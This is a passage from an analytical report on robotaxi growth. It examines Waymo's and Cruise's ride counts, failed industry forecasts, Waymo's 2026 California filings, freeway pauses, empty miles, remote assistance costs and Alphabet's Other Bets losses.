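The number of rides per car also casts some doubt on Cruise's July presentation. Vogt said that demand would greatly exceed supply for several years, but 10,000 rides a week from 390 cars is fewer than four per car per day, so the cars were far from fully used. The true rate was somewhat higher, because 390 was a peak and the service ran for limited hours in some places. Still, Cruise seems to have been growing mainly by adding cars paid for by its parent company, GM, which made it vulnerable once GM lost patience.

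Readers who concluded that robotaxis in general had failed were also wrong. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said at the time that discrediting one company discredited the whole industry, because all the companies made the same claims. The industry recovered faster than that implied, with all of the growth coming from Waymo. According to Our World in Data, passengers in California's driverless taxis travelled less than half a million miles a month until the middle of 2024, and nearly five million in September 2025.

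### Promises and forecasts with dates

Most company promises made before 2020 failed completely. Brooks tracks several of them. In 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted a million self-driving Tesla taxis on the road by the end of 2020, but there were none. Uber once expected to have 75,000 autonomous vehicles in 2019 and driverless taxis in 13 cities by 2022, but it had neither.

Musk's figure of one million counted cars that Tesla's customers would own and that a software update would turn into robotaxis. The cars existed, but the software was not ready. The disengagement reports, despite their faults, contained a useful hint of this. Tesla's filing for 2019 listed only one autonomous trip, of 12 miles around its headquarters. The company said that it learned from its customers' cars instead of from test vehicles, so 12 miles understates its work. But a company about to launch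 a million driverless taxis would probably have wanted to test some on public roads first.

Since 2023 some forecasts have been too low. Stewart projected two paths from his 2024 estimate of 27 million autonomous miles. Most American driving would be autonomous by about 2034 if miles tripled every year, or by about 2044 if they grew by 75 percent a year, Waymo's average from 2014 to 2024. The slower path would put Waymo at about 90 million miles a year by the third quarter of 2026, and the faster one at about 280 million. The actual rate was probably about 190 million.

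The ten-year average was too low because it included the years around 2020, when Waymo had stopped adding test miles and had barely begun to drive without a human. The 2014–2019 average had been too high as a guide to those years. Neither period resembled the one after it because the limit on mileage had changed. At first the limit was how many test drivers Waymo employed, then whether the software could drive without them, and then how fast the company could expand a working service. Brooks, who was right about Tesla and Uber, also underestimated this expansion when he expected Waymo to be in ten cities in 2026.

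Forecasters who started from recent ride counts did better. *How many paid Waymo rides per week at the end of 2025?* was a question on Manifold, a prediction market where most users bet play money. In about March 2025, when Waymo's latest figure was 200,000, bettors gave a 63 percent chance to a result between 400,000 and 800,000 and an 18 percent chance to a higher one. The result was about 450,000, within the range they favored, though their odds leaned a little high, with a median between 550,000 and 600,000. However, they were forecasting less than a year ahead, and most simple rules also do well over that period.

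It is too early to check long-range fleet forecasts this way. In 2020 the research firm BloombergNEF expected 27 million robotaxis worldwide by 2040, which is close to what Goldman Sachs's current forecast would give if extended past 2035. The long-term expectation has therefore changed little in six years, although almost every short-term forecast failed during that time.

The table sets out the main cases.

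| Indicator | Date | Reading at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's test miles | 2018 to early 2020 | Exponential progress, with many cities soon | Hundreds of rides a week in August 2021 |
| Vehicle orders | 2018 | Up to 82,000 vehicles; a million trips a day from the Jaguars alone | About 4,000 vehicles and more than 500,000 rides a week in 2026 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2019 and 2020 | Waymo and Cruise about level | Cruise lost its permit in 2023; California dropped the measure in 2026 |
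| Tesla's promised robotaxis | 2019 | A million by the end of 2020 | None by that date |
| Waymo's driverless miles | January 2023 | Tripling each year, so 16 million by July 2025 | 100 million by July 2025 |
| Cruise's weekly rides | July 2023 | Exponential growth, faster than Waymo's | No driverless rides by November 2023; GM ended funding in December 2024 |
| Crash rates in San Francisco | January 2024 | Waymo below Uber's drivers and Cruise above, on little data | Waymo expanded and Cruise closed |
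| Bets on Waymo's weekly rides | About March 2025 | Most likely 400,000 to 800,000 at the end of the year | About 450,000 |

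## What limited Waymo's growth in 2026

In February 2026 Waymo set a target of more than a million paid rides a week by the end of the year. It reached 500,000 in March. In early December, when the service covered 15 markets, TechCrunch still gave "more than 500,000" as the latest figure, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The true number was probably a little higher. If each car outside California gave 12 to 18 rides a day, the national total in September was between 500,000 and 570,000 a week, about half the target.

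People who think robotaxis are taking off blame the shortfall on a shortage of cars, which money and time can fix. If they are right, the cars would have been busy, riders would have waited, and fares would have stayed high. Sceptics suspect that Waymo is running short of riders at its current fares, in which case cars would have driven around empty while waits shortened and fares fell. A third possibility is that regulators, or faults in Waymo's own software, kept the cars off roads where people wanted to go. Rides should then have dropped when Waymo lost access to those roads and recovered when it got it back.

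### California month by month

California's filings are the only public record detailed enough to test these predictions. The table's rates for April, June, July and August, and September come from Hubbard. The others are calculated from monthly and quarterly totals and could be off by a few thousand.

| Month in 2026 | Rides a week in California | Events |
|---|---|---|
| January | 298,000 | Waymo applies to serve more of the state |
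| February | 305,000 | |
| March | 308,000 | |
| April | 330,400 | |
| May | 325,000 | Freeway rides stop on 19 May |
| June | 315,000 | Free Ojai rides begin |
| July and August | 288,000 | Freeways start to reopen at the end of July; the CPUC approves the application on 14 August |
| September | 357,000 | San Diego opens |

Third-quarter rides totaled 4.08 million, 3 percent fewer than in the second quarter, because July and August were weak. September was still Waymo's busiest month ever in the state, with 50 percent more rides than September 2025. But growth had slowed, with Waymo adding about 60,000 weekly rides between January and September 2026, as many as it had added in the four months before January.

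Comparisons with 2025 need some care. Donnelly notes that Waymo temporarily suspended operations in June 2025 after protests against immigration enforcement in Los Angeles and San Francisco led to vandalism. Ridership stayed depressed until September, so Hubbard prefers September's 50 percent growth to the quarter's 53 percent, though the difference is small.

The same percentages imply that Waymo's weekly rides rose by about a quarter in September 2025, from about 187,000 in July and August to about 235,000. They rose 24 percent in September 2026. Neither the protests nor the 2026 freeway pause can explain both increases. Lower demand in summer, when residents and students are away, could explain part of both, but two years are too few to establish a seasonal pattern.

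### How the Driverless Digest changed its explanation

Hubbard's newsletter, the *Driverless Digest*, published four analyses of these filings during the year. The first, based on January to March data, found that growth was slowing. *Waymo's Bumpy Month* (2026) reported that Waymo had gained 14,800 weekly rides in January but only 2,700 in a later month. It linked the slowdown to the six cities Waymo had just opened in Florida, Texas and Tennessee, which were absorbing the company's resources.

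Matthew Raifman then argued in the newsletter that growth was slowing, but not simply for lack of demand. He found that the share of miles driven with a passenger aboard had risen from 45 percent to around 58 percent as the service matured. If demand had been weakening, that share should have fallen. April figures published later also fit his view, with weekly rides rising by about 22,000 that month, twice the combined gain of February and March.

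By the third analysis, weekly trips were falling, and the newsletter suggested that the freeway pause might be the reason. It proposed checking the next filing to see whether trips rebounded once freeways reopened and whether the average trip lengthened again.

Hubbard reported in November that both had happened, but the share of miles without a passenger had also risen, from 41.1 to 47.9 percent. That reversed about half of the improvement Raifman had found and removed much of the best evidence that California had unmet demand. Hubbard thinks the fleet may have grown faster than demand. Waymo may also have been preparing cars to serve new territory, or may have distributed them badly while freeways were only partly open.

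### The freeway pauses

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Problems began in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones six times in nine days. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

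In a filing with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the Bay Area incidents to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day and in June recalled 3,871 of them to change the software. Riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami lost freeway trips, including rides to the airport, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pauses freeway rides to improve response in construction zones* (2026).

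No regulator ordered the pause in May. It is therefore evidence that the software was a limit, and only indirectly that regulation was.

The pause probably reduced Waymo's rides. Weekly rides in California fell by about 5 percent between April and June, and May's figure is roughly what a sudden drop on 19 May would produce. The pause is a weaker explanation for the further 9 percent fall in July and August, when Waymo lost no more roads and was starting to regain some.

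Trip lengths also suggest that the freeway closures had a modest effect. The average trip fell only from 4.0 miles in May to about 3.9 in June. It then rose to 4.25 miles for July through September, although freeways were closed in July and reopened gradually after that. Hubbard concludes that something besides freeways, perhaps the larger service area, was making trips longer.

The second halt was more serious because the software fix had not worked. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California DMV barred the company from all the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the incidents happened after Waymo had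 taken corrective action for those in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The California ban has no end date and will last until Waymo satisfies the DMV that it has corrected the faults.

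Potter (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that only five of Waymo's 15 metropolitan areas had freeway service. But those five (the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin) held at least 3,100 of the 3,800 or so cars in Bloomberg's September list. If the new ban reduces rides as much as the first pause seems to have, California's weekly rides will fall about 17,000 below their September level.

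Weather also limited Waymo's growth. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. In mid-November, several cars stalled in heavy rain in San Francisco, and Waymo stopped service for a day. On 23 November, it suspended service across the Bay Area ahead of more storms without giving a return date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The Bay Area has almost a third of Waymo's cars. A human driver can decide street by street whether a road is passable, but for now Waymo responds to a bad forecast by suspending service.

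### The permit for 18 counties

The CPUC's decision of 14 August 2026 is the clearest case of a regulator controlling how fast Waymo grew. Huneycutt's letter gives the dates of Waymo's earlier applications, which show how unusual the delay was.

| What Waymo asked for | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
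| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| 18 counties and the Ojai | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

The 2022 application was for a new kind of permit, and the commissioners voted on it. Later applications requested changes to that permit, which staff could approve. Based on approval times in 2024 and 2025, approval of the latest request should have come in March.

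Waymo caused part of the delay itself. In 2024 and 2025 it applied to the CPUC within nine days of getting the DMV's clearance, but this time it took 68 days.

San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, that the service would harm taxi drivers, and that cities should have a say. Commission staff rejected the protest because the commission had already settled those policy questions. According to Infobae's *El vacío regulatorio que te permite viajar gratis en Waymo* (2026), a complaint from a union of ride-hailing drivers had more effect, prompting the commission's question about unaccompanied minors. The commission and Waymo then extended the deadline for a decision to 25 September.

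Ars Technica reported in July that the delay was slowing Waymo down. The delay did hold up San Diego, which opened 18 days after the approval, but service there started with only dozens of cars. Even 90 cars giving 24 rides a day each would provide about 15,000 rides a week, a fifth of California's gain in September.

Elsewhere the permit has not yet led to many rides. Waymo said that expansion would be "gradual and guided by its safety framework", according to the Los Angeles Times. In Mass Transit's *Waymo announces huge expansion across Bay Area, but when will it start?*, Scott Moura, who studies self-driving cars at the University of California, said the timing depended on performance. He expected service to reach the East Bay, across the water from San Francisco, within a year. He named reliable data connections as a challenge because a car that loses its connection may get stuck. Waymo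 would have expanded faster after getting the permit if permission had been its only constraint.

The delay may have distorted the reported ride count more than it reduced actual rides. Waymo probably reported its free Ojai trips in the separate pilot filing, which Hubbard's series does not seem to include. If so, some trips would have dropped out of the series as Waymo put more Ojais on the road over the summer, then returned once the commission allowed fares.

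Waymo had about 300 Ojais in its commercial fleet when it opened the vehicle to all riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). If 200 of them were in California and each gave 18 rides a day, they would account for about 25,000 rides a week, over a third of the September jump. The pilot filing for July to September would show whether this happened.

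Politicians closed off some markets outside California. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, dropped a proposal for robotaxi pilots outside New York City after pressure from unions and drivers, according to Money.bg's *Хиляди съкратени на Запад карат за Uber*. Her decision does not explain the missing half-million rides in 2026, because upstate New York would have contributed few of them, but it matters more for forecasts that run into the 2030s.

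### Fares, waits and market share

Changes in fares and waiting times were consistent with a shortage of riders. Sherwood News reported that Obi, a firm that compares ride-hailing prices, found that waits for a Waymo outside peak hours had fallen and were often about the same as for Uber and Lyft. Waymo's 30 to 40 percent price premium had narrowed considerably and almost disappeared on longer trips, partly because Uber and Lyft had raised their prices.

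The other reason is that Waymo had lowered its own fares. A company with far more would-be riders than its cars can serve has little need to cut fares, though it might still do so to win future customers.

Cars were probably still scarce at busy times. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced Premier, an invitation-only membership that lets frequent riders "skip the line" for a monthly fee, which few people would pay if they never had to wait. Members also get 10 percent back on their trips, which looks more like an incentive to ride more often.

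YipitData, a market research firm, estimates each company's share of ride-hailing spending from the emailed receipts of about 1.5 million American accounts. Știrile ProTV's *Robotaxiurile încep să muște serios din piața Uber* gives Waymo's share of spending on trips that begin and end inside its service areas:

| City | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 16% | 15% |
| Los Angeles | 17% | 15% |
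| Phoenix | 19% | 16% |

The table is evidence against a take-off, but weaker evidence than it seems. June fell in the middle of the freeway pause. Lower fares reduce a company's share of spending even if it gives as many rides as before. YipitData also warns that Waymo's share can appear to fall when the company expands into neighbourhoods where fewer people use it at first.

The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) reported an older YipitData estimate of Waymo's share in San Francisco, 27 percent in June 2025, which would make the decline much steeper. The two estimates probably cover different areas, because a fall from 27 to 15 percent is hard to believe when Waymo's Californian rides have grown by more than half since the summer of 2025.

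Waymo may be running out of people who readily choose a robotaxi, even though about 85 percent of spending in these cities still goes to Uber and Lyft. The app analytics firm Apptopia found that Waymo lost ground in the first half of 2026 among riders aged 26 to 45, its core customers, and described this as "mature-user saturation". Meanwhile, Waymo gained younger riders, and fewer of them stopped using the app. Apptopia considered this encouraging because young riders will reach the ages at which people spend most on rides.

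Competition from other robotaxis explains little of the slowdown. Zoox roughly doubled its monthly app users between January and June, but its rides in San Francisco were free. In August, Waymo was the only company selling driverless rides in California, according to The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026).

In December Waymo let 13- to 17-year-olds with a parent's permission ride alone in Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando, San Antonio and Tampa, as Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reported. All six cities opened in 2026. A company turning riders away there would have little reason to invite more, so the change suggests that Waymo has spare cars in its newest markets. (In California account holders must still be 18.)

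### Where the cars went

Bloomberg's September 2026 list, as Herger reproduced it, can be used to compare old markets with new ones. Most of its figures are minimums, so the densities in the last column are approximate.

| Area | Opened | Cars | Square miles served | Cars per square mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 2023 | over 1,200 | over 330 | 3.6 |
| Los Angeles | 2024 | over 900 | over 120 | 7.5 |
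| Phoenix | 2020 | over 500 | 350 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 2025 | over 300 | 150 | 2.0 |
| Atlanta | 2025 | over 200 | over 100 | 2.0 |
| Miami | 2026 | over 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Nashville | 2026 | over 100 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Dallas | 2026 | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Orlando | 2026 | over 50 | 60 | 0.8 |
| Houston | 2026 | over 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| San Antonio, Denver, San Diego, Tampa | 2026 | dozens each | 50 to 60 each | under 2 |

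The nine areas that opened in 2026 together had about 700 cars. A recall in December 2025 covered about 3,000 cars, so the fleet grew by about 800 between then and September. On these rough numbers, nearly all the added cars went to new cities. This supports the view in *Waymo's Bumpy Month* that growth in California slowed because Waymo was building up elsewhere.

Opening cities with only one or two cars per square mile reduces rides in the short run, because the nearest car is often far away, so riders wait longer and cars drive further to reach them. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* estimates about 250,000 rides a week in San Francisco, 100,000 in Phoenix and 90,000 in Los Angeles. With the September fleets, that comes to nearly 30 rides per car per day in San Francisco and Phoenix and 14 in Los Angeles. Phoenix is an exception, with many rides per car even though its cars are spread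 almost as thinly as Houston's.

Sacra's estimates should be used with caution, because the fleet figures may be from a different date than the ride figures. Their total for San Francisco and Los Angeles, 340,000 rides a week, is higher than the state filings show for any month from January to August but lower than September's 357,000. If the estimates are roughly right, cars have spare capacity in Los Angeles as well as in the newest cities. Los Angeles has the densest fleet on the list but provides half as many rides per car as San Francisco.

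The recalls also show that fleet growth slowed during the year. Waymo had about 2,000 cars in August 2025, 3,000 in December, at least 3,871 in June 2026 (the number it recalled over the freeway fault), and about 4,000 in October. The fleet grew by about 250 cars a month in late 2025, about 145 a month in the first half of 2026, and hardly at all over the summer.

The earlier estimate of 24 rides per car per day for the spring assumed a fleet of 3,000. If the fleet grew evenly between December and June, it had about 3,450 cars in mid-March, which lowers the estimate to about 21 rides per car per day.

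Waymo aimed to have 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). At 18 rides per car per day, that fleet would provide about a million rides a week, which was also Waymo's target. The company missed both targets by about half. In that sense, supporters are right that it could not have reached a million rides a week without more cars.

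Another 4,000 cars would not necessarily have brought another half-million rides. In California, where the fleet is largest, cars drove more miles without passengers in the third quarter while total rides fell. Extra cars would have helped at peak times and in thinly served cities, but many would have driven around empty that summer. More cars would probably raise ridership only if freeways reopened, the service area grew, or fares fell further.

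Waymo borrowed $5 billion in the autumn and plans to use some of it to reach 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). That would take more than 1,100 new cars a month, over four times the fastest rate of the past year. At 18 rides per car per day, 20,000 cars would provide about 2.5 million rides a week.

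## Whether more rides mean a working business

Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars would multiply its rides about fivefold, but ridership would grow just as quickly even if the company lost money on every trip. Cruise's rides were growing by about half each month while GM covered its losses. Whether Waymo has a working business depends on how much each ride costs to provide, and the public record has detailed information about its miles but little about its finances.

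### Empty miles from 2023 to 2025

Abdelhalim, a researcher in urban studies and planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the fullest account of Waymo's empty driving in May 2026. He used Waymo's reports to the CPUC from August 2023, when the company began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco, to December 2025. Waymo keeps most of the trip-level data confidential, so he calculated its empty miles from the monthly state totals of completed trips, passengers and miles in each of the commission's three periods. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but state totals don't show which miles were driven in San Francisco and which in Los Angeles, or whether an empty car was circling the block or heading to a busier district.

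The data cover 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles. Trips, miles and passengers each grew by about 15 percent a month on average. Growth reached 50 percent a month in mid-2024, when Waymo expanded in Los Angeles and dropped its waiting list in San Francisco. Over the whole period, cars had a passenger aboard for 53.6 percent of their miles.

The table adds later and intermediate figures to Abdelhalim's. The Overhead Wire's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo's Deadheading and Utilization* gives the shares for January 2024 and September 2025, and the 2026 rows come from Hubbard's totals.

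| Period | Share of miles with a passenger | Empty miles per trip |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 36% | 5.1 |
| January 2024 | 48.5% | – |
| September 2025 | 55.7% | – |
| End of 2025 | 55–57% | 2.8 |
| April–June 2026 | 58.9% | 2.8 |
| July–September 2026 | 52.1% | 3.9 |

Part of the early improvement came from shorter drives to pick-ups, which Abdelhalim attributes to a larger fleet and more riders. The time cars waited between passengers also fell by about 3 percent a month, to about 18 minutes at the end of 2025. That rate would put the wait at around 45 minutes when the service began. The average over the whole period was 28.6 minutes.

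The other part came from longer trips. The figures imply that the average passenger trip grew from about 2.9 miles in August 2023 to about 3.6 miles at the end of 2025. Longer trips raise the share of miles with a passenger even if cars drive as far empty for each ride. Abdelhalim thinks trips got longer because Waymo expanded into suburbs and onto freeways.

Miles driven while waiting for a request rose and fell over the 29 months with no trend, even as the number of trips multiplied. They made up most of the empty driving in June 2026, at 1.8 of the 2.8 empty miles per trip.

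### Comparison with human drivers

Human ride-hailing drivers cover more than 40 percent of their miles without a paying passenger, according to a 2019 estimate that Abdelhalim cites. Waymo did no better in late 2025, at 43 to 45 percent. Some people had expected it to do much better because one company controls the whole fleet and can direct every car. David Zipper, a transport writer, told Streetsblog California's *Why, Robot* that industry insiders had assured him empty driving would fall to very low levels.

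Abdelhalim told Streetsblog California that the result did not surprise him, because Waymo has to spread its cars over the city from depots, while Uber's drivers start from their homes, which are already spread out. He said a bigger fleet shortens each pick-up but also puts more empty cars on the road, which cancels some of the benefit.

The same share of empty miles affects ride-hailing and robotaxi companies differently. When an Uber driver cruises without a fare, the driver pays for the energy and the wear on the car, and loses the time. Waymo pays for its own empty miles, although it pays no wage to anyone in the car.

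Pooling, in which strangers share a car, could cut empty miles per passenger. Waymo's cars carried about 1.4 passengers per trip throughout the study, and Abdelhalim reads this as a sign that riders have little interest in sharing.

### The third quarter of 2026

From July to September 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, 18 percent more than in the previous quarter, while rides fell 3 percent. Hubbard found that miles with no ride assigned rose by 50 percent. The cars had no passengers for more than 4 million of the roughly 5 million extra miles. Empty miles per ride rose from 2.8 to 3.9, undoing about half of the improvement since August 2023.

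Hubbard's possible explanations come down to too many cars for the demand, or cars in the wrong places, and both could be partly true.

Waymo's drives to pick-ups seem to have become longer. If it simply had too many cars for its riders, they would have become shorter, because the nearest free car would usually have been closer. The drives averaged 1.0 mile per trip in June. If that was typical of the second quarter, the 50 percent rise in waiting miles leaves about 1.2 miles per trip for pick-ups in the third. This figure is rough, but any plausible value for the second quarter still gives an increase. A surplus of cars is therefore probably not the whole explanation, and some cars were probably in the wrong places or spread over a larger area.

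If the cause was a temporary mismatch, the share of miles with a passenger should recover in the filing for October to December. The new freeway ban and the storm closures will make that filing harder to interpret.

### Remote assistance

There were 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter. Stops per 100 rides rose from about 3.3 to 4.0. The number of stops was therefore proportional to miles driven rather than to rides, and an empty car may need help as often as one carrying passengers.

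This matters for cost only if remote help is expensive. Waymo has about 70 remote-assistance agents on duty at any time, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Waymo gave the figure in a February reply to Senator Ed Markey's questions about its remote staff. Its fleet was then about 3,300 cars, or roughly 47 per agent on duty.

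That looks far better than the six cars per remote worker that Goldman Sachs assumed for 2025, and better than the 26 it projects for 2035. But one measure may count posts and the other employees. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes at least four full-time employees, so seventy posts would need about 300 people. That is one person for every 11 cars, which falls between Goldman Sachs's two figures.

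The letter also makes it unlikely that Waymo has a hidden cost from remote driving. Waymo told Markey that its remote agents usually give advice within seconds, and that a car can reject it. It said a separate team in the United States could move a stopped car a short distance at walking pace, but had never done so outside training.

The cost is modest even at a high estimate of $50 an hour per post. Staffing 70 posts around the clock would then cost about $31 million a year, or about $1.50 a ride at 400,000 rides a week. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the agents are in the Philippines. Representative Buddy Carter has asked the Department of Transportation to investigate that arrangement, so Waymo may have to move that work to the United States, but $50 an hour already allows for American wages.

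Robotaxis need other labour besides remote advice. Waymo pays a contractor, Moove, to charge, clean and maintain vehicles, according to Sacra, and that probably takes more people than remote advice does. The amount of work also grows with the number of cars and the miles they drive, with or without passengers.

Collisions did fall, which should reduce spending on repairs and insurance. Waymo reported 201 in California in the third quarter, down from 291, counting every contact, however slight. The rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the CPUC has published comparable data. Hubbard calculates that collisions per ride also fell, by about 29 percent, so the extra empty miles do not explain the drop.

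### Alphabet's Other Bets

Alphabet does not publish Waymo's accounts, but reports Waymo within a segment called Other Bets. In the third quarter of 2026, the segment took in $372 million, 8 percent more than a year earlier, and lost $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The table also includes figures for the first two quarters, from Alphabet's (2026) quarterly report.

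| Quarter | Revenue, 2025 | Revenue, 2026 | Operating loss, 2025 | Operating loss, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $450 million | $411 million | $1.23 billion | $2.10 billion |
| April–June | $373 million | $382 million | $1.25 billion | $1.80 billion |
| July–September | about $344 million | $372 million | $1.43 billion | $2.05 billion |
| Total | about $1.17 billion | $1.17 billion | $3.90 billion | $5.95 billion |

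Over nine months, the segment's revenue did not grow and its loss rose by about half. These figures don't show that Waymo's ride growth brought in no money, because the segment combines several businesses and the businesses in it changed during the year.

- Verily, a health-data company, was part of Alphabet until early 2026. It then raised $300 million from investors and Alphabet gave up its controlling stake, according to Fierce Biotech's *Verily banks $300M to accelerate AI road map, transitions to independent company*. Losing control of a company normally takes its sales out of the parent's accounts, so revenue for 2025 probably includes Verily and most of 2026 does not.
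- GFiber, which sells home internet connections, still counts towards the segment until Alphabet completes a deal to give up control of it, which it expected to do in late 2026. Alphabet stopped charging depreciation on GFiber's equipment once it had agreed the deal, so the segment's loss for 2026 is smaller than it would have been under the old treatment.
- Alphabet keeps some shared AI research outside its segments. If Waymo benefits from that research, the segment's loss understates what Waymo costs.

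The revenue figure includes other businesses, so it doesn't show Waymo's growth separately. If Waymo gave about 150,000 more rides a week than in the summer of 2025, at about $20 each, it would have added around $40 million to the quarter's revenue. That is more than the segment's total increase of $28 million, so the other businesses probably shrank or left the segment.

The $2.05 billion loss covers other businesses, engineers working on future software, and preparations in cities that have not opened, as well as rides. Dividing it by 6.5 million rides, a quarter's worth at 500,000 a week, gives more than $300 a ride, but that is not an estimate of what a ride costs. Alphabet attributes the increase in the loss in the first half of the year to employees' pay, fees to outside firms and a combination of smaller items. Higher pay for engineers would show that Waymo was still spending like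 a research project, if most of the pay was Waymo's, but not that rides had become less profitable.

Waymo has covered its costs with money from investors and lenders. According to Sacra, Alphabet put in $13 billion of the $16 billion that Waymo raised in February. Waymo borrowed for the first time in October, taking a $5 billion loan led by PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street. The lenders expect to be repaid, which is mild evidence that the business is sound, though Alphabet's backing must also reassure them. The loan is large compared with Waymo's income. At an assumed rate of 7 percent, the interest would be $350 million a year.

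### Revenue and cost per vehicle

Outside estimates are the only source for Waymo's revenue. Sacra puts it at $125 million a year at the end of 2024, $284 million at the end of 2025 and $355 million in February 2026, each scaled up from a shorter period. At 400,000 rides a week, the latest figure works out to about $17 a ride, while Sacra elsewhere gives a typical price of about $20. Discounts or the trips Waymo sells through Uber might explain the difference, but so would a 15 percent error in either estimate.

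$355 million a year across about 3,300 cars is about $108,000 per car. A car that gave 18 rides a day at $20 each would bring in about $131,000 a year.

Understanding Robots' *How Waymo plans to grow its fleet and stay ahead of Tesla* puts the rumoured price of a Jaguar robotaxi at about $150,000: $70,000 for the car, $30,000 for sensors and other hardware, and $50,000 for taking the car apart and fitting them. Estimates for the newer Ojai run from $70,000 to $125,000. The Chinese-made van itself is cheap, but the United States put a 102.5 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024. Sacra expects the purpose-built vehicles to cost less than $50,000, which looks optimistic while that tariff lasts.

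The table shows how much of a car's price each ride has to cover if the car is in service for five years, an assumption made for illustration.

| Price of the car | 12 rides a day | 18 rides a day | 24 rides a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $6.85 | $4.57 | $3.42 |
| $100,000 | $4.57 | $3.04 | $2.28 |
| $70,000 | $3.20 | $2.13 | $1.60 |

Understanding Robots considers vehicle supply the biggest obstacle to Waymo's growth and eventual profit, and argues that making money with a $150,000 car is hard. The table supports this for a quiet city, where the car alone would take a third of a $20 fare, compared with about a sixth in a busy city. Doubling the rides per car cuts the car's cost per ride as much as halving its price, so cheaper cars would not help much if they gave far fewer rides.

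The cars account for little of the loss at Other Bets, the Alphabet segment that includes Waymo. Four thousand vehicles at $150,000 each, spread over five years, cost $30 million a quarter, or about 1.5 percent of the segment's reported quarterly loss. One quarter's loss would buy 20,000 cars at $100,000 each, the fleet that Waymo wants by the end of 2027. Most of the money must be going elsewhere, probably much of it to staff, since Alphabet lists employee pay among the causes of the growing loss.

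Sacra estimates Waymo's cost at about $1.40 a mile. If that applies to every mile, empty or not, a ride in the second quarter, which took 6.7 miles of driving, cost $9.40 and left $10.60 of a $20 fare. A ride in the third quarter took 8.2 miles and cost $11.40, so the extra empty driving would have used up about a fifth of that $10.60. The true effect was probably smaller, since some costs, such as cleaning after a ride, do not rise with empty miles.

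Sacra also estimates that in its most mature markets, such as San Francisco, Waymo keeps about 63 percent of its revenue after paying the costs that rise with each ride, or $12.60 of a $20 fare. The two estimates are roughly consistent if San Francisco does better than the average. Both come from outside the company and leave out the cost of engineers.

Competition could shrink this margin. Goldman Sachs estimated in September that Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab could cost up to 30 cents a mile less to run than Waymo's cars, according to Benzinga's *Tesla Cybercab Could Beat Waymo on Cost* (2026). Sacra puts Tesla's advantage at about 60 cents a mile. If Waymo responded by cutting fares 10 percent, it would give up about $2 a ride, the same amount that extra empty miles cost it in the third quarter.

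### What would show growth without subsidy

Investors subsidise rides when their money pays for rides that will never cover their own cost, but a company with profitable rides may also raise money to grow. If each car earns $10.60 a ride after running costs and gives 18 rides a day, it earns about $70,000 a year, and 4,000 cars earn $280 million. That would pay for about 2,800 new cars at $100,000 each, enough to grow the fleet by 70 percent in a year. Waymo's reported goal of 20,000 cars would require another 16,000 in little more than a year, so even a healthy company would need outside money to reach it. Ramirez, in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, attributes the goal to people familiar with the matter.

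Engineering is the other large cost, and rides will eventually have to cover it. If Waymo's fixed costs were as large as the whole Other Bets loss, about $8 billion a year at the third quarter's rate, it would need about 16 million more rides a week, each contributing $10, to cover them. That is about 17 percent of today's American ride-hailing trips. If rides doubled every year from a million a week, Waymo would reach that number around the end of 2030. On the straight-line projection, it would still be far short by 2031. If Waymo accounts for half the loss, it would need 8 million more rides a week. These are crude estimates, but at Waymo's present size even a good margin on each ride covers only a small part of the engineering cost, which is why the growth rate matters so much to its investors.

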